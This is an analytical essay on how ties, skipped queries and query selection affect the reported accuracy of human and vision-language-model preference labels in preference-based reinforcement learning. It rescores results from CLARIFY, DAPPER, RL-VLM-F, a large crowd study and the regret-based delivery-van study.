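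In the CLARIFY test, labelers could skip unclear queries. Mu, Hu and colleagues used reward gaps of 300, 100 and 10 for two robot-arm tasks, dial-turn and hammer, and gaps of 30, 10 and 1 for walker-walk. A 50-step segment can earn at most 500 points in the arm tasks and 50 in walker-walk, so the three gaps are 60%, 20% and 2% of the maximum in every task. Labelers answered a larger share of queries, and answered more accurately, when the gap was larger.

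The appendix reports 20 queries for each gap "across 3 random seeds", which could mean a total of 20 or 60 per gap. If the total was 20 and the labelers skipped half, each remaining answer would change the accuracy by 10 percentage points.

The results support the general idea behind CLARIFY's scripted teacher but not its exact rule. If the average reward is 5 per step, the teacher's narrower skip band ends at a gap of 125. The people saw no gaps between 100 and 300 on the arm tasks, so the test can't show whether 125 is a realistic limit. The people also made more mistakes on close pairs that they chose to answer, which the teacher never does.

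The labelers knew what the reward functions measured, which gave them an advantage over outsiders. CLARIFY's walker-walk instructions name the parts of the reward: labelers should choose the robot that stands more stably ("the standing reward"), then the one that moves better ("the move reward"), then the one with the better posture ("the upright reward"). Outsiders with vaguer instructions would probably agree with the known reward less often.

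The instructions could also cause disagreements because they rank the parts in strict order, whereas the known reward combines them into a single number. A labeler who follows the instructions must choose a robot that stands slightly more stably, even if it moves much more slowly and has the lower return, and that answer would count as an error.

The human test in *DAPPER* was stricter. Five participants each judged the same 105 pairs of robot videos in random order, so no one could score higher by getting easier pairs. A reference video above each pair showed the target behaviour, and participants compared only the robot's height and tilt. They could also answer "Can't decide". When the two robots' distances from the target differed by more than 0.3 on the study's scale, all decisive answers were correct, and above 0.4 nobody chose "Can't decide".

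### CLARIFY's walker-walk table under other scoring rules

Mu, Hu and colleagues also trained agents on their own labels for walker-walk. They compared queries chosen by CLARIFY with queries chosen by the disagreement-based method OPRL, and ran each method three times. They report that they answered 63.33% of CLARIFY's queries with 87.08% accuracy, and 53.33% of OPRL's queries with 66.67% accuracy.

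They define accuracy as agreement between human labels and the ground truth. A skipped query has no label, so this should be answered-only accuracy. The reported accuracy is also too high for the other two scoring rules, provided that it and the 63.33% answered share describe the same queries. Even if every decisive answer were right, all-query accuracy would be 63.33% and half-credit accuracy would be 81.7%.

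The other scores follow from the two reported figures:

| Measure | CLARIFY's queries | OPRL's queries | Lead in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered share | 63.3% | 53.3% | 10.0 ± 21 |
| Answered-only accuracy | 87.1% | 66.7% | 20.4 ± 23 |
| All-query accuracy | 55.2% | 35.6% | 19.6 ± 24 |
| Half-credit accuracy | 73.5% | 58.9% | 14.6 ± 17 |

CLARIFY scores higher under every rule because labelers answered more of its queries and answered them more accurately. Its lead is smallest with half credit, which gives both methods 50% on the queries that labelers skipped.

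The margins in the last column come from the standard deviations across the three runs. For the last two rows, they also assume that the answered share and the accuracy varied independently. Every margin is larger than the lead beside it, so three runs are too few to rule out that the methods are equally good on any of these measures. A separate test on dial-turn, hammer and walker-walk gives some support to CLARIFY's lead. CLARIFY's queries again had the higher answered share and accuracy on these tasks, with 20 labels per run and three runs per method.

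The agents trained on the human labels reached average returns of 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. With the scripted teacher and a skip setting of 0.5, the two methods reached 796 and 646. Those runs used 200 queries each instead of 100, so the difference doesn't show how much worse the human labels were.

### How many queries the percentages cover

According to the appendix, labelers gave 100 labels in each run of the walker-walk experiment. The answered shares suggest a smaller number. If each run had 100 queries, its answered share would be a whole percentage. The only three whole percentages with CLARIFY's average of 63.33% and standard deviation of 8.50 points are 55%, 60% and 75%. For OPRL, they are 45%, 55% and 60%. (Both results use the standard deviation that divides by the number of runs, since the other common formula has no solution for OPRL.)

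All six answered shares are multiples of 5%, which would be unlikely with 100 queries per run but is certain with 20. The counts would then be 11, 12 and 15 out of 20 for CLARIFY and 9, 11 and 12 for OPRL. The algorithm requested labels in batches of 20, so the researchers may have calculated the share from one batch per run.

The accuracy figures don't fit these counts. No combination of correct answers out of 11, 12 and 15 averages 87.08%. For OPRL, some combinations out of 9, 11 and 12 do average 66.67%, but their standard deviations are far larger than the reported 4.71 points. Assuming 100 queries per run, no combination matches both the reported average and standard deviation for either method. The answered share and the accuracy therefore probably come from different sets of answers, unless the table contains an error. The rescored percentages are also estimates because they apply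 the accuracy from one set to the answered share from another.

Knowing which method had selected a pair may also have influenced whether labelers skipped it. Neither appendix describes hiding this information from them. An author who expected one method's queries to be clear might unconsciously have tried harder to answer them.

### Easy queries and skilled labelers

Suppose a labeler is right on 95% of pairs with a wide reward gap and 60% of pairs with a narrow one. The labeler's accuracy is 88% if one selection method supplies 80% wide pairs, and 67% if another supplies only 20%. These scores are close to CLARIFY's and OPRL's, even though the labeler's skill is the same in both cases.

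In general, accuracy is a weighted average over bands of reward gaps,

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g A_g,$$

where $A_g$ is the labeler's accuracy in band $g$ and $w_g$ is the share of the decisive answers that fall in it. A labeler's skill affects $A_g$, while the choice of queries mainly affects $w_g$. A method that avoids close pairs raises the total without making anyone a better judge.

Mu, Hu and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish CLARIFY's pairs more easily. They are right to draw a conclusion about the queries, and Mu, Luan and colleagues do the same for S-EPOA, whose queries had a higher match rate than those of three other methods, again with 20 labels per run and three runs. It would be a mistake to quote 87% as the accuracy of human labelers, or to compare it with the accuracy of different labelers on different queries.

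The scripted teacher's results suggest that query selection could explain the whole difference in human accuracy between CLARIFY and OPRL. With a skip setting of 0.5, that teacher counted 46.86% of CLARIFY's walker-walk queries as clear, but only 15.64% of OPRL's. People answered 63.33% of CLARIFY's queries and 53.33% of OPRL's, so they must have answered many pairs that the teacher would have skipped. If they answered every clear pair correctly and guessed on the other pairs they answered, their accuracy would be 87.0% for CLARIFY and 64.7% for OPRL, close to the reported 87.1% and 66.7%.

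The calculation shows that labelers with exactly the same skill could have produced both accuracy figures, but the match does not prove that they did. The scripted and human figures come from different runs with different numbers of queries, and people probably made some mistakes on clear pairs and did better than chance on some close ones.

Comparing answers within the same band of reward gaps would separate the two effects. A researcher would report the share of pairs answered and the accuracy in each band, then combine the bands with the same weights for both methods. With equal numbers of wide and narrow pairs, the hypothetical labeler above scores 77.5% whichever method chose the queries. Any remaining difference would have to come from something other than gap size.

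The fixed-gap tests in both papers have most of this design, but they are too small for such comparisons. A researcher needs about 250 decisive answers on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 85% accuracy in one band, but S-EPOA's labelers judged 60 queries per gap.

Equal gaps don't guarantee equal difficulty either. A gap of 10 points may be obvious when one robot has fallen over and hard to see when both are walking. A comparison of two labelers is better when both see the same pairs, as in the *DAPPER* study. Selection methods can't be compared this way because each method chooses its own pairs.

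### No-preference answers in RL-VLM-F

Wang and colleagues reported results by reward gap for the vision language models that label image pairs in RL-VLM-F. They used Gemini-Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for cloth folding, where Gemini-Pro performed poorly. Both models date from 2023, so the results are of limited use for judging current models.

The model labels each pair in two steps. It first describes both images and compares them with the goal. A second prompt contains this description and asks for the label, which may be "no preference". When Wang and colleagues asked for the label in a single step, the agents did worse on three of four tasks.

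To check the labels, Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten bins by the difference in task progress, such as how far the robot had pulled out a drawer. For each bin, they plotted the percentages of correct, incorrect and no-preference answers. Correct answers generally became more common as the difference grew, while incorrect and no-preference answers became less common. The trend was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal. Correct answers outnumbered incorrect ones on all seven tasks.

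With all three percentages, readers can apply the scoring rule they prefer. Easy pairs can't inflate a bin's score much, because the pairs in each bin have similar gaps. A single overall figure would again depend on how many pairs fell into each bin.

However, task progress determines a pair's bin, while the environment's reward function, which may include other terms, determines the correct answer. In Sweep Into, where a robot arm pushes a cube into a hole, the reward function also rewards grasping the cube. Wang and colleagues had made the robot invisible in the images to focus the model on the objects. The images therefore didn't show whether the robot was grasping the cube, so the model could choose the image with the cube nearer the hole and still be marked wrong.

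Agents trained on the model's labels did better on Sweep Into than agents trained on the reward function's labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because of the reward function's grasping term, since the robot can push the cube without grasping it. If so, some of the model's labels that were scored as incorrect were better for training than the reward function's labels.

RL-VLM-F leaves no-preference pairs out of reward learning. Most of these pairs differ little in progress, so the remaining labels come mainly from easier pairs. Dropping them seems to have done little harm, since the agents matched or beat those trained on ground-truth labels on six of the seven tasks. But the main experiments do not test keeping the pairs as ties, which might have done better still.

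### Later machine labelers

More recently, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested how label accuracy affects learning by replacing the vision language model with a program that gave the right label with a fixed probability. Agents generally learned faster with more accurate labels. They still learned the task when every label was wrong, because the method uses labels only for extra guidance and keeps the task's true reward.

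The program's errors were random, so it reversed obvious comparisons as often as close ones. The errors in RL-VLM-F were more common on close pairs, where a wrong label usually does less damage. A vision language model with 80% accuracy would therefore probably be a better teacher than a program that reverses 20% of its labels at random. The same researchers note that a model may be unable to match the true labels at all, because an image from one fixed camera omits some of the information that determines them.

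*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses such labels to train the agent directly. Without a reward model, researchers can't look for bad labels by comparing the learned reward with the known one, so checking the labels themselves becomes more important.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a few labeled pairs to generate labels for many others. It compares the generated labels with those of a scripted teacher, excluding pairs that the teacher rated equal. Accuracy was between 90.3% and 98.8% on six of the seven tasks listed, and 67.0% on the seventh, sweep-into.

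That rule removes ties in the answer key but not undecided answers from the labeler. If the key has no tie band, it excludes few pairs in most robot tasks, but with a wide band it could exclude most of the hard pairs. The low score on sweep-into may mean that the generated labels were poor, or it could reflect a problem with the key, as Wang and colleagues suspected for the same task.

An experiment with GPT-5 in *DAPPER* gives the clearest evidence that query selection changes a labeler's score. GPT-5 compared two robot videos with a reference video, using three frames from each. Because vision language models rarely chose "Can't decide" on their own, the researchers added a statistical rule to the prompt. Under this rule, GPT-5 was to estimate the robot's height and tilt in each frame and apply Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If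 neither feature differed significantly, it was to answer "Can't decide".

The researchers used this labeler with two sources of queries. The baseline compared clips from a single policy, while DAPPER compared clips from separately trained policies and favored pairs that it expected to be distinguishable. Each method had up to 1,000 queries per run and five runs. The first two rows below come from the reported averages, and the other two are calculated from them:

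| Measure | DAPPER's queries | Baseline queries | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered share | 76.4% | 53.1% | 23.3 |
| Answered-only accuracy | 84.7% | 61.9% | 22.8 |
| All-query accuracy | 64.7% | 32.9% | 31.8 |
| Half-credit accuracy | 76.5% | 56.3% | 20.2 |

Both columns used the same model and prompt, so the difference must come from the queries or from chance. Even with five runs, the 95% margin for the lead in answered-only accuracy is more than 20 points. Half-credit accuracy again has the smallest lead, but all-query accuracy has the largest, because the baseline left many queries undecided.

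*DAPPER* attributes the baseline's low accuracy to overconfidence. This is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5 declined to choose on 46.9% of the baseline queries once it had the statistical rule. The rule is also rough, because its test treats three frames from one video as independent measurements, which they are not. With a significance limit of 0.1 for each of two features, even a test that worked as intended could find a false difference in up to 19% of pairs with identical postures.

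Like RL-VLM-F, DAPPER leaves undecided pairs out of reward learning, but it uses them, together with the decided pairs, to train a second network that predicts whether a labeler will be able to choose. It uses these predictions to select queries and also rewards the agent for behaviour that differs visibly from earlier policies. When the selection favoured distinguishable pairs too strongly, the queries became less varied and the agent needed more of them.

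## A crowd study with fifty raters per pair

The human tests in the S-EPOA and CLARIFY papers covered a few dozen pairs at each reward gap, and the labelers knew the reward functions. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple instead hired a crowd of 2,033 people from 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 answers. Fifty people judged each pair. In the first round of feedback, the human and synthetic labels covered the same clips, so neither source had easier queries.

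### Three tasks for one simulated walker

A two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues trained one agent on the crowd's labels, one on a synthetic labeler's labels, and one directly on the task's reward. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

Feedback came in ten rounds, the first after 10,000 training steps and the last after 190,000. Training then continued to step 500,000 without new labels. The reward model received 100 labeled pairs per round. The researchers showed the crowd 200 pairs per round so that enough would remain after removing those that raters could not judge.

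Raters could prefer either clip, call them equal or answer "cannot tell". The instructions for walking came from Christiano and colleagues and put movement to the right first. If two robots are about equal on that, the rater should prefer the one whose centre is higher. This tie-breaker gives raters less reason to answer "equal". Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar instructions for standing and running.

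Before the first round, the agents had only explored, without any task information, so they all behaved identically. The crowd could therefore judge the same 200 pairs three times, as examples of standing, walking and running. In later rounds, each agent produced its own clips, and the human and synthetic labels no longer covered the same pairs.

### From fifty votes to one label

The researchers stored the majority answer for each pair and discarded the pair if that answer was "cannot tell". They discarded 27 of the 200 pairs in the first round and no more than 27 in any later round.

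The paper doesn't say whether a majority means more than half the votes or just the most votes. The second is more likely. Agreement in the first round was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so many pairs probably had no answer with 26 votes, yet the paper mentions no discards for that reason. If the most common answer wins, 14 votes can be enough if the other answers get 12 each.

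Four invented sets of votes show what this rule can do. The last column gives an alternative label, in which each clip gets its own votes plus half the tie votes, and "cannot tell" votes are left out:

| First | Second | Equal | Cannot tell | Stored label | Label from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 11 | 6 | 15 | First is better | (0.60, 0.40) |
| 17 | 16 | 3 | 14 | First is better | (0.51, 0.49) |
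| 13 | 12 | 14 | 11 | Tie | (0.51, 0.49) |
| 12 | 11 | 13 | 14 | Discarded | (0.51, 0.49) |

In the last three rows, the raters are almost evenly divided between the clips, but the stored results are a preference, a tie and a discard. The first two rows produce the same decisive label, although 15 and 14 of the 50 raters could not tell which clip was better.

The number of discarded pairs is a poor measure of how often individual raters answered "cannot tell". A discarded pair has at least 14 "cannot tell" votes, but a kept pair can have up to 24. With 27 of the 200 pairs discarded, 4% to 55% of the individual answers could have been "cannot tell".

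The rule also records a split between the two clips as a clear preference, even if the split is 25 to 24. Other studies record disagreement as a tie. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), five raters compare two dialogue systems, and a 2:2:1 split between the three answers becomes a tie. Raters who clicked at random would each answer "tie" a third of the time, but this rule would record a tie for 58% of the pairs. *SIPO* (2025), which evaluates image generators, uses groups of four raters and records an evenly split group as a tie. It then takes a majority vote across three groups and records a tie if there is no majority. In both studies, a final tie label could mean either that the raters saw no difference or that they disagreed about which was better.

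With few raters, the order in which a rule ranks the possible answers can matter a great deal. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses 10,461 comparisons of language model answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, so the experts' "majority" label depends on a convention for about half the data. The study's rule ranked answer A over answer B, and both over a tie. Moving the tie between A and B changed the result for the study's six models. The reverse order, with B first, did not change it, and the study attributes the difference to an excess of B answers in the data.

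*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, describes majority voting as erasing disagreement and discusses keeping the distribution of labels instead. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that on 79.4% of its 107 prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three annotators, which choosing a single winner can hide. Metcalf and colleagues had fifty votes per pair, enough to train on vote shares, but they used the majority answers.

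### The ceiling that ties place on label matching

The researchers gave each crowd-labeled pair a synthetic label and counted how often the two labels matched. In the first round, the labels matched on 71% of pairs for stand, 75% for walk and 58% for run. These figures cover the 173 pairs that remained after the discards, so each has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

Since the synthetic labeler never tied in this round and a match requires identical labels, every crowd tie counts as a mismatch. If $t$ is the share of kept pairs with a tie label and $p$ is the crowd's answered-only accuracy,

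$$\text{matching} = (1 - t)\,p \le 1 - t.$$

Label matching is therefore all-query accuracy on the kept pairs, and even a crowd whose every decisive label was right could not score above $1 - t$. The paper shows the spread of labels in plots but gives no number for the tie share. The accuracy of the decisive labels would be as follows for different values:

| Tie share | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
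| 0% | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| 10% | 79% | 83% | 64% |
| 20% | 89% | 94% | 73% |
| 25% | 95% | 100% | 77% |

The ceiling also means that the unknown tie share is at most 29% for stand, 25% for walk and 42% for run. Metcalf and colleagues say the proportion of tied pairs was similar on all three tasks, so it was probably not much above 25% on any of them. If so, the crowd must have preferred the lower-return clip on at least about 17% of the run pairs, so ties alone cannot explain why run has the lowest matching.

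A score of 58% also looks worse than it is, because ties lower the chance level below 50%. If a fifth of the labels were ties and the crowd guessed on the rest, only 40% would match.

Discarding pairs, by contrast, raises the score. Counting all 27 discarded pairs as non-matches lowers the score to about 0.61 for stand, 0.65 for walk and 0.50 for run. Giving each one half a point would make the scores 0.68, 0.72 and 0.57. The published figures therefore count ties as errors but leave out skips.

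### Agents trained on the first round

After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents for another 20,000 steps on each set of labels. They report a normalized return, which is the true reward an agent collects divided by that of the agent trained directly on the true reward, averaged over training:

| Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
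| Synthetic labeler | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Crowd's lead | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Human labels gave the better result on every task, even though the score uses the same reward function that produced the synthetic labels. The score of 1.01 for run is relative to an agent that had also trained only briefly, on the hardest of the three tasks, so it does not mean that the robot had learned to run.

The researchers attribute the advantage to the crowd's ties. At this stage, most clips show more or less random movement, and the synthetic labeler still picks a winner for each pair, while the crowd could call two such clips equal. B-Pref's finding that an Equal teacher can beat a perfect one makes this explanation plausible.

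No experiment in the paper removed only the ties, however. The crowd's labels also differed from the synthetic ones on pairs where the crowd preferred the lower-return clip. Those choices may have helped if people saw something in a clip, such as a promising posture, that its short-term reward did not reflect. Three further label sets, made from the same answers, would separate these effects:

| Label set | Pairs with a crowd preference | Pairs with a crowd tie |
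|---|---|---|
| Crowd (tested) | Crowd's choice | Tie |
| Synthetic (tested) | Higher return | Higher return |
| Synthetic plus crowd ties | Higher return | Tie |
| Crowd with ties replaced | Crowd's choice | Higher return |
| Crowd with ties skipped | Crowd's choice | No label |

If ties caused the gain, adding them to the synthetic labels should produce it, and replacing them in the crowd's labels should remove it. Training on only the crowd's decisive labels would show whether the tie labels themselves help or whether it is enough to avoid ranking those pairs. The researchers had enough data for this, because any crowd label that matched the synthetic one must have been decisive. Even for run, that gave them at least 100 labels, enough for a full training set.

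If the tie share was similar on all three tasks, it cannot explain why the gain was more than three times as large for walk as for run. The differences may also be partly due to chance. The table of first-round results doesn't give the spread between runs, but the paper reports it for the average over the first 190,000 steps. If the first-round scores varied as much, the 95% margins for the differences would be roughly 0.14 for stand, 0.19 for walk and 0.20 for run, each larger than the difference itself.

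The comparison does not test skips. The synthetic labeler labeled only the 173 pairs that the crowd had kept, so neither agent's labels included the 27 pairs that most confused the raters.

### The reversal after the last round

The early advantage did not last. In the full training runs, the agents were about equal until the final labels arrived at step 190,000. After that, the agents with synthetic labels did better on all three tasks:

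| Task | Human, to step 190,000 | Synthetic, to step 190,000 | Human, later | Synthetic, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide an agent when its behaviour is already close to the target. The synthetic labeler can still rank two good clips by a small difference in return. The reward learned from the crowd also did not generalize as well to behaviour the agent had not yet produced. The crowd also scores lower whenever its idea of a task persistently differs from the reward function. On the walk task, for example, the agent trained by people learned to run, with both feet off the ground at once.

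The late gap is largest for stand, at 0.35, even though ties became steadily rarer there. For walk and run, ties and preferences looked about equally common in the last round, but the gaps are only 0.11 and 0.07. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had simply stopped seeing differences. The raters had not become more divided either, since Fleiss' kappa had risen to 0.45 by the last round, much higher than in the first. Their labels still produced a worse reward than the synthetic ones, so high agreement between raters does not guarantee labels that train a good agent.

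The paper is not entirely consistent about how ties changed over time. Overall, they became slightly less common. For walk and run, one passage describes ties falling until step 90,000, rising, and then falling steadily until the last round. Another describes them increasing again after step 110,000. Without the tie share for each round, readers can't tell which is right.

The missing shares also make the trend in label matching hard to interpret. Matching for walk dropped in the last two rounds, which Metcalf and colleagues take as further evidence that people were guiding the agent less well. But more ties would also lower the score, even if the decisive labels were as accurate as before. If half the walk labels in the last round were ties, for example, matching could not exceed 50%. For stand and run, matching rose slightly in those rounds, although the agents trained on the crowd's labels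 fell behind there too.

### Removing the pairs on which raters disagreed

Researchers often try to improve noisy labels by keeping only the pairs on which raters agree. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first-round labels. They trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 with the lowest agreement:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
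|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |

Agents trained on the most contested pairs did worst on every task, so agreement between raters carries some information about label quality. But removing contested pairs made the agents worse on two tasks, and the small improvement on the run task was within one standard deviation.

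The filter was fairly mild. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest groups shared 27 pairs. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so most of the "highest" group was contested too. If the pairs' contributions to quality simply added up, a random set should fall between the lowest and highest groups. On stand and walk it beat both, possibly because a mixed set contains more varied behaviour. CLARIFY's agents also did worse when the algorithm always chose the clearest pairs. Chance could also explain the result, because each filtered group was one fixed selection, while the random result probably averages over ten different selections.

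The test's meaning for ties depends on how the researchers measured agreement. Their score compares the votes with an even distribution, which they describe as (0.5, 0.5), the code for a tie, and is zero when the two match. If they first converted the votes to that two-number format, a pair that all fifty raters called equal would get the lowest possible score. If they instead used votes over four answers, as they suggest elsewhere, the same pair would get the highest score. The formula does not show which format they used, because its printed constant does not give the stated maximum of 1 under either reading.

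Under the first reading, the highest-agreement set would contain few ties, and the results for stand and walk would support the researchers' explanation for the early gain. After filtering, the human labels lost their advantage on stand (0.55 against 0.54 for the synthetic labels) and fell behind on walk (0.56 against 0.69). The result for run would not fit the explanation, since human labels did better there after filtering. Under the second reading, the set would still include pairs that nearly everyone called equal, so the test would provide little evidence about ties.

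In either case, filtering by agreement could raise measured accuracy while making the training data worse. Clear pairs are usually easier, so a researcher who kept only those would probably report that more labels matched the known reward, but the agents trained on them did worse on stand and walk.

### Later studies and the missing tie shares

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a crowd of this size. The closest comparison, from about the same time, is Uni-RLHF, for which Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 crowd workers and trained agents on their labels and on synthetic ones. The crowd's labels gave the better average score on all five Atari games, with the largest relative gain on Breakout (33.5 against 3.0). On nine simulated walking and running datasets, the result depended on the training algorithm. With the same type of reward model, the crowd's labels averaged 73.3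 and the synthetic ones 73.7 under IQL, but 51.9 and 74.8 under TD3BC. Workers could answer "equal", but the results compare only the trained agents, so they do not show how much ties contributed.

Uni-RLHF also discarded labels from workers whose accuracy on a small set of expert-labeled pairs was too low. That accuracy, like any other, depends on how ties are scored. If the experts picked a winner on most close pairs, a worker who honestly answered "equal" on them would look inaccurate and could be filtered out.

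More recent robot studies either offer no tie option or don't report how often raters skipped. Taranovic and colleagues collected 500 comparisons for each of two robot-arm tasks from ten people who were not authors, but gave them no tie option. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three annotators compare agents without knowing which was which, and allowed them to skip. Its account of this test gives preference rates, such as a rise from 33.1% to 65.4% when the reward model also learned from people's reasons, but not the number of skips. A rate of 33.1% is a clear defeat if the annotators always chose, but a draw if they skipped a third of the comparisons and the rate counts those skips in the total.

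*PRIMT* (2025) compares its labels with the known reward and reports the results more usefully, with separate percentages for correct, incorrect and undecided answers. But its labelers are AI models, so the percentages don't show how often people tie or skip.

Published tie shares for human labelers come mainly from comparisons of text. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people each judged 100 pairs of reasoning paths, with two tie labels available. The study reports each annotator's full distribution of answers, with tie-versus-single ratios between 41% and 53%. All three gave the same answer on 70 of the 100 pairs, so frequent ties are compatible with good agreement, at least for trained annotators with a detailed protocol.

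Even for a single source, the tie share depends on how researchers calculate it. *TODO* (2024) counts ties in 29.4% of a published collection of Chatbot Arena conversations. Lee found a median tie share of only 11.4% across pairs of models on the same website, with a tenth of the pairs above 22.9%. The first figure weights every conversation equally, while the second weights every pair of models equally, and the data also differ. Because ties are more common between closely matched models, a share measured on one selection of pairs may be far off for another. Using studies of text to fill in the missing numbers for robot clips is therefore risky.

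## When people and the reward function disagree about what is a tie

For robot clips, the accuracy figures in the earlier sections score preference labels against the clips' returns. This is a fair test only if people also judge a clip by the reward collected during it. If they judge it partly by what is likely to happen afterward, they may not see two clips with equal returns as a tie.

### Two segments with equal returns

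Suppose a delivery van drives on a grid. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the episode. Two segments of three moves start on the same square, four moves from the destination. In the first, the van drives toward the destination and ends one move away. In the second, it drives in the opposite direction and ends seven moves away. Both segments have a return of −3, so the reward gap is zero, but most people would choose the first.

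The score for that sensible choice depends on how the key handles equal returns. Three-way accuracy counts it as an error and gives full credit for "equal". B-Pref's perfect teacher picks the second clip when returns are equal, so the choice counts as correct only if the chosen clip is shown second. If one of the first van's moves lost 2 points instead of 1, its return would be −4, and the key would rank the worse drive higher.

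Such pairs are common when the reward stays constant until the end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of chess, go, soccer and tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. The problem is probably smaller in the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, where the reward rises as the arm makes progress, so the return reflects some of what a person sees.

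### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues call the sum of rewards in a segment its partial return, to distinguish it from the return of a whole episode. The partial-return model applies the Bradley-Terry model to these sums and gives each van a 50% chance of being preferred.

Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent can still collect from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_H$ is

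$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_H)\right].$$

The bracket contains the reward collected in the segment plus the most that can still follow. A segment with only optimal moves has zero regret, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The probability of preferring the first segment is then

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)]\right)}.$$

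For the two vans, the numbers are:

| | Toward the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | 47 | 47 |
| Return of the segment | −3 | −3 |
| Best possible total from the end | 50 | 44 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret | 99.8% | 0.2% |

When actions have random results, the regret model scores each decision by its expected outcome. Buying a winning lottery ticket can therefore count as a bad decision despite its high partial return. The regret and partial return models give the same probabilities if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance.

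Partial return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the first car's crash would come after its clip ends. The second clip has the lower regret, and the researchers expect their readers to prefer it.

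### The delivery study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues collected preferences on a 10-by-10 grid like the one above. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point, a roadblock subtracts 1, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the episode. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares. This makes the task a demanding test of the regret model, which assumes people recognize optimal behaviour.

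The subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They read instructions that expressed the rewards as dollars and told them to maximize the van's profit. To learn the rules, they drove the van on several practice maps, with one or two rules per map, and twice on the map used in the study. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

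Knox and colleagues encoded "same" as (0.5, 0.5) and excluded "can't tell". Their dataset has 1,812 answers from 50 people, counting "same" and decisive answers together. These people saw at most 2,500 pairs, so at most about 28% of their answers were "can't tell". The researchers published the dataset, so readers can count the ties and score them under any rule.

The 50 people were selected from 143 participants. The researchers removed 58 who scored too low on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The second check is a reasonable way to catch inattention, but it also removes people for disagreeing with the reward. Any accuracy calculated from the remaining answers would be higher than the accuracy for everyone who passed the test.

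### How well the models predicted the answers

Knox and colleagues report the cross-entropy loss on answers held out from fitting:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 |

The regret model's loss is 0.120 lower than that of an uninformed 50% prediction, and the partial return model's is 0.073 lower. We cannot convert these losses into the share of answers each model would get right. They also include an unavoidable loss of at least 0.693 on every tie answer.

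A second test held the difference in partial return fixed. Among pairs with a difference of −1, and again among pairs with a difference of −2, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Partial return cannot explain this correlation, since the difference is the same for every pair within a group.

The last model in the table has separate weights for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. Pure regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and pure partial return to 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94. People therefore weighted the value of the van's final position almost as heavily as the reward along the way, but gave the value of its starting position only about half the weight it has under regret.

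An answer key based on regret would therefore contain its own mistakes. Suppose one van starts three moves from the destination and reaches it, while another starts ten moves away and drives three moves along the best route. Both have zero regret, so the regret model rates them equal, although their returns are 48 and −3. The fitted weights predict that nearly 90% of people would choose the van that arrives. For the two vans in the first example, they predict that about 87% would choose the one heading for the destination, well below the regret model's 99.8%.

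### The effect on accuracy

Suppose a labeler names the segment that people on reflection consider better with probability $a$, and the returns name the other segment on a share $q$ of the pairs. If the labeler is equally reliable on both kinds of pair, the accuracy measured against the returns is

$$(1 - q)\,a + q\,(1 - a) = a - q\,(2a - 1).$$

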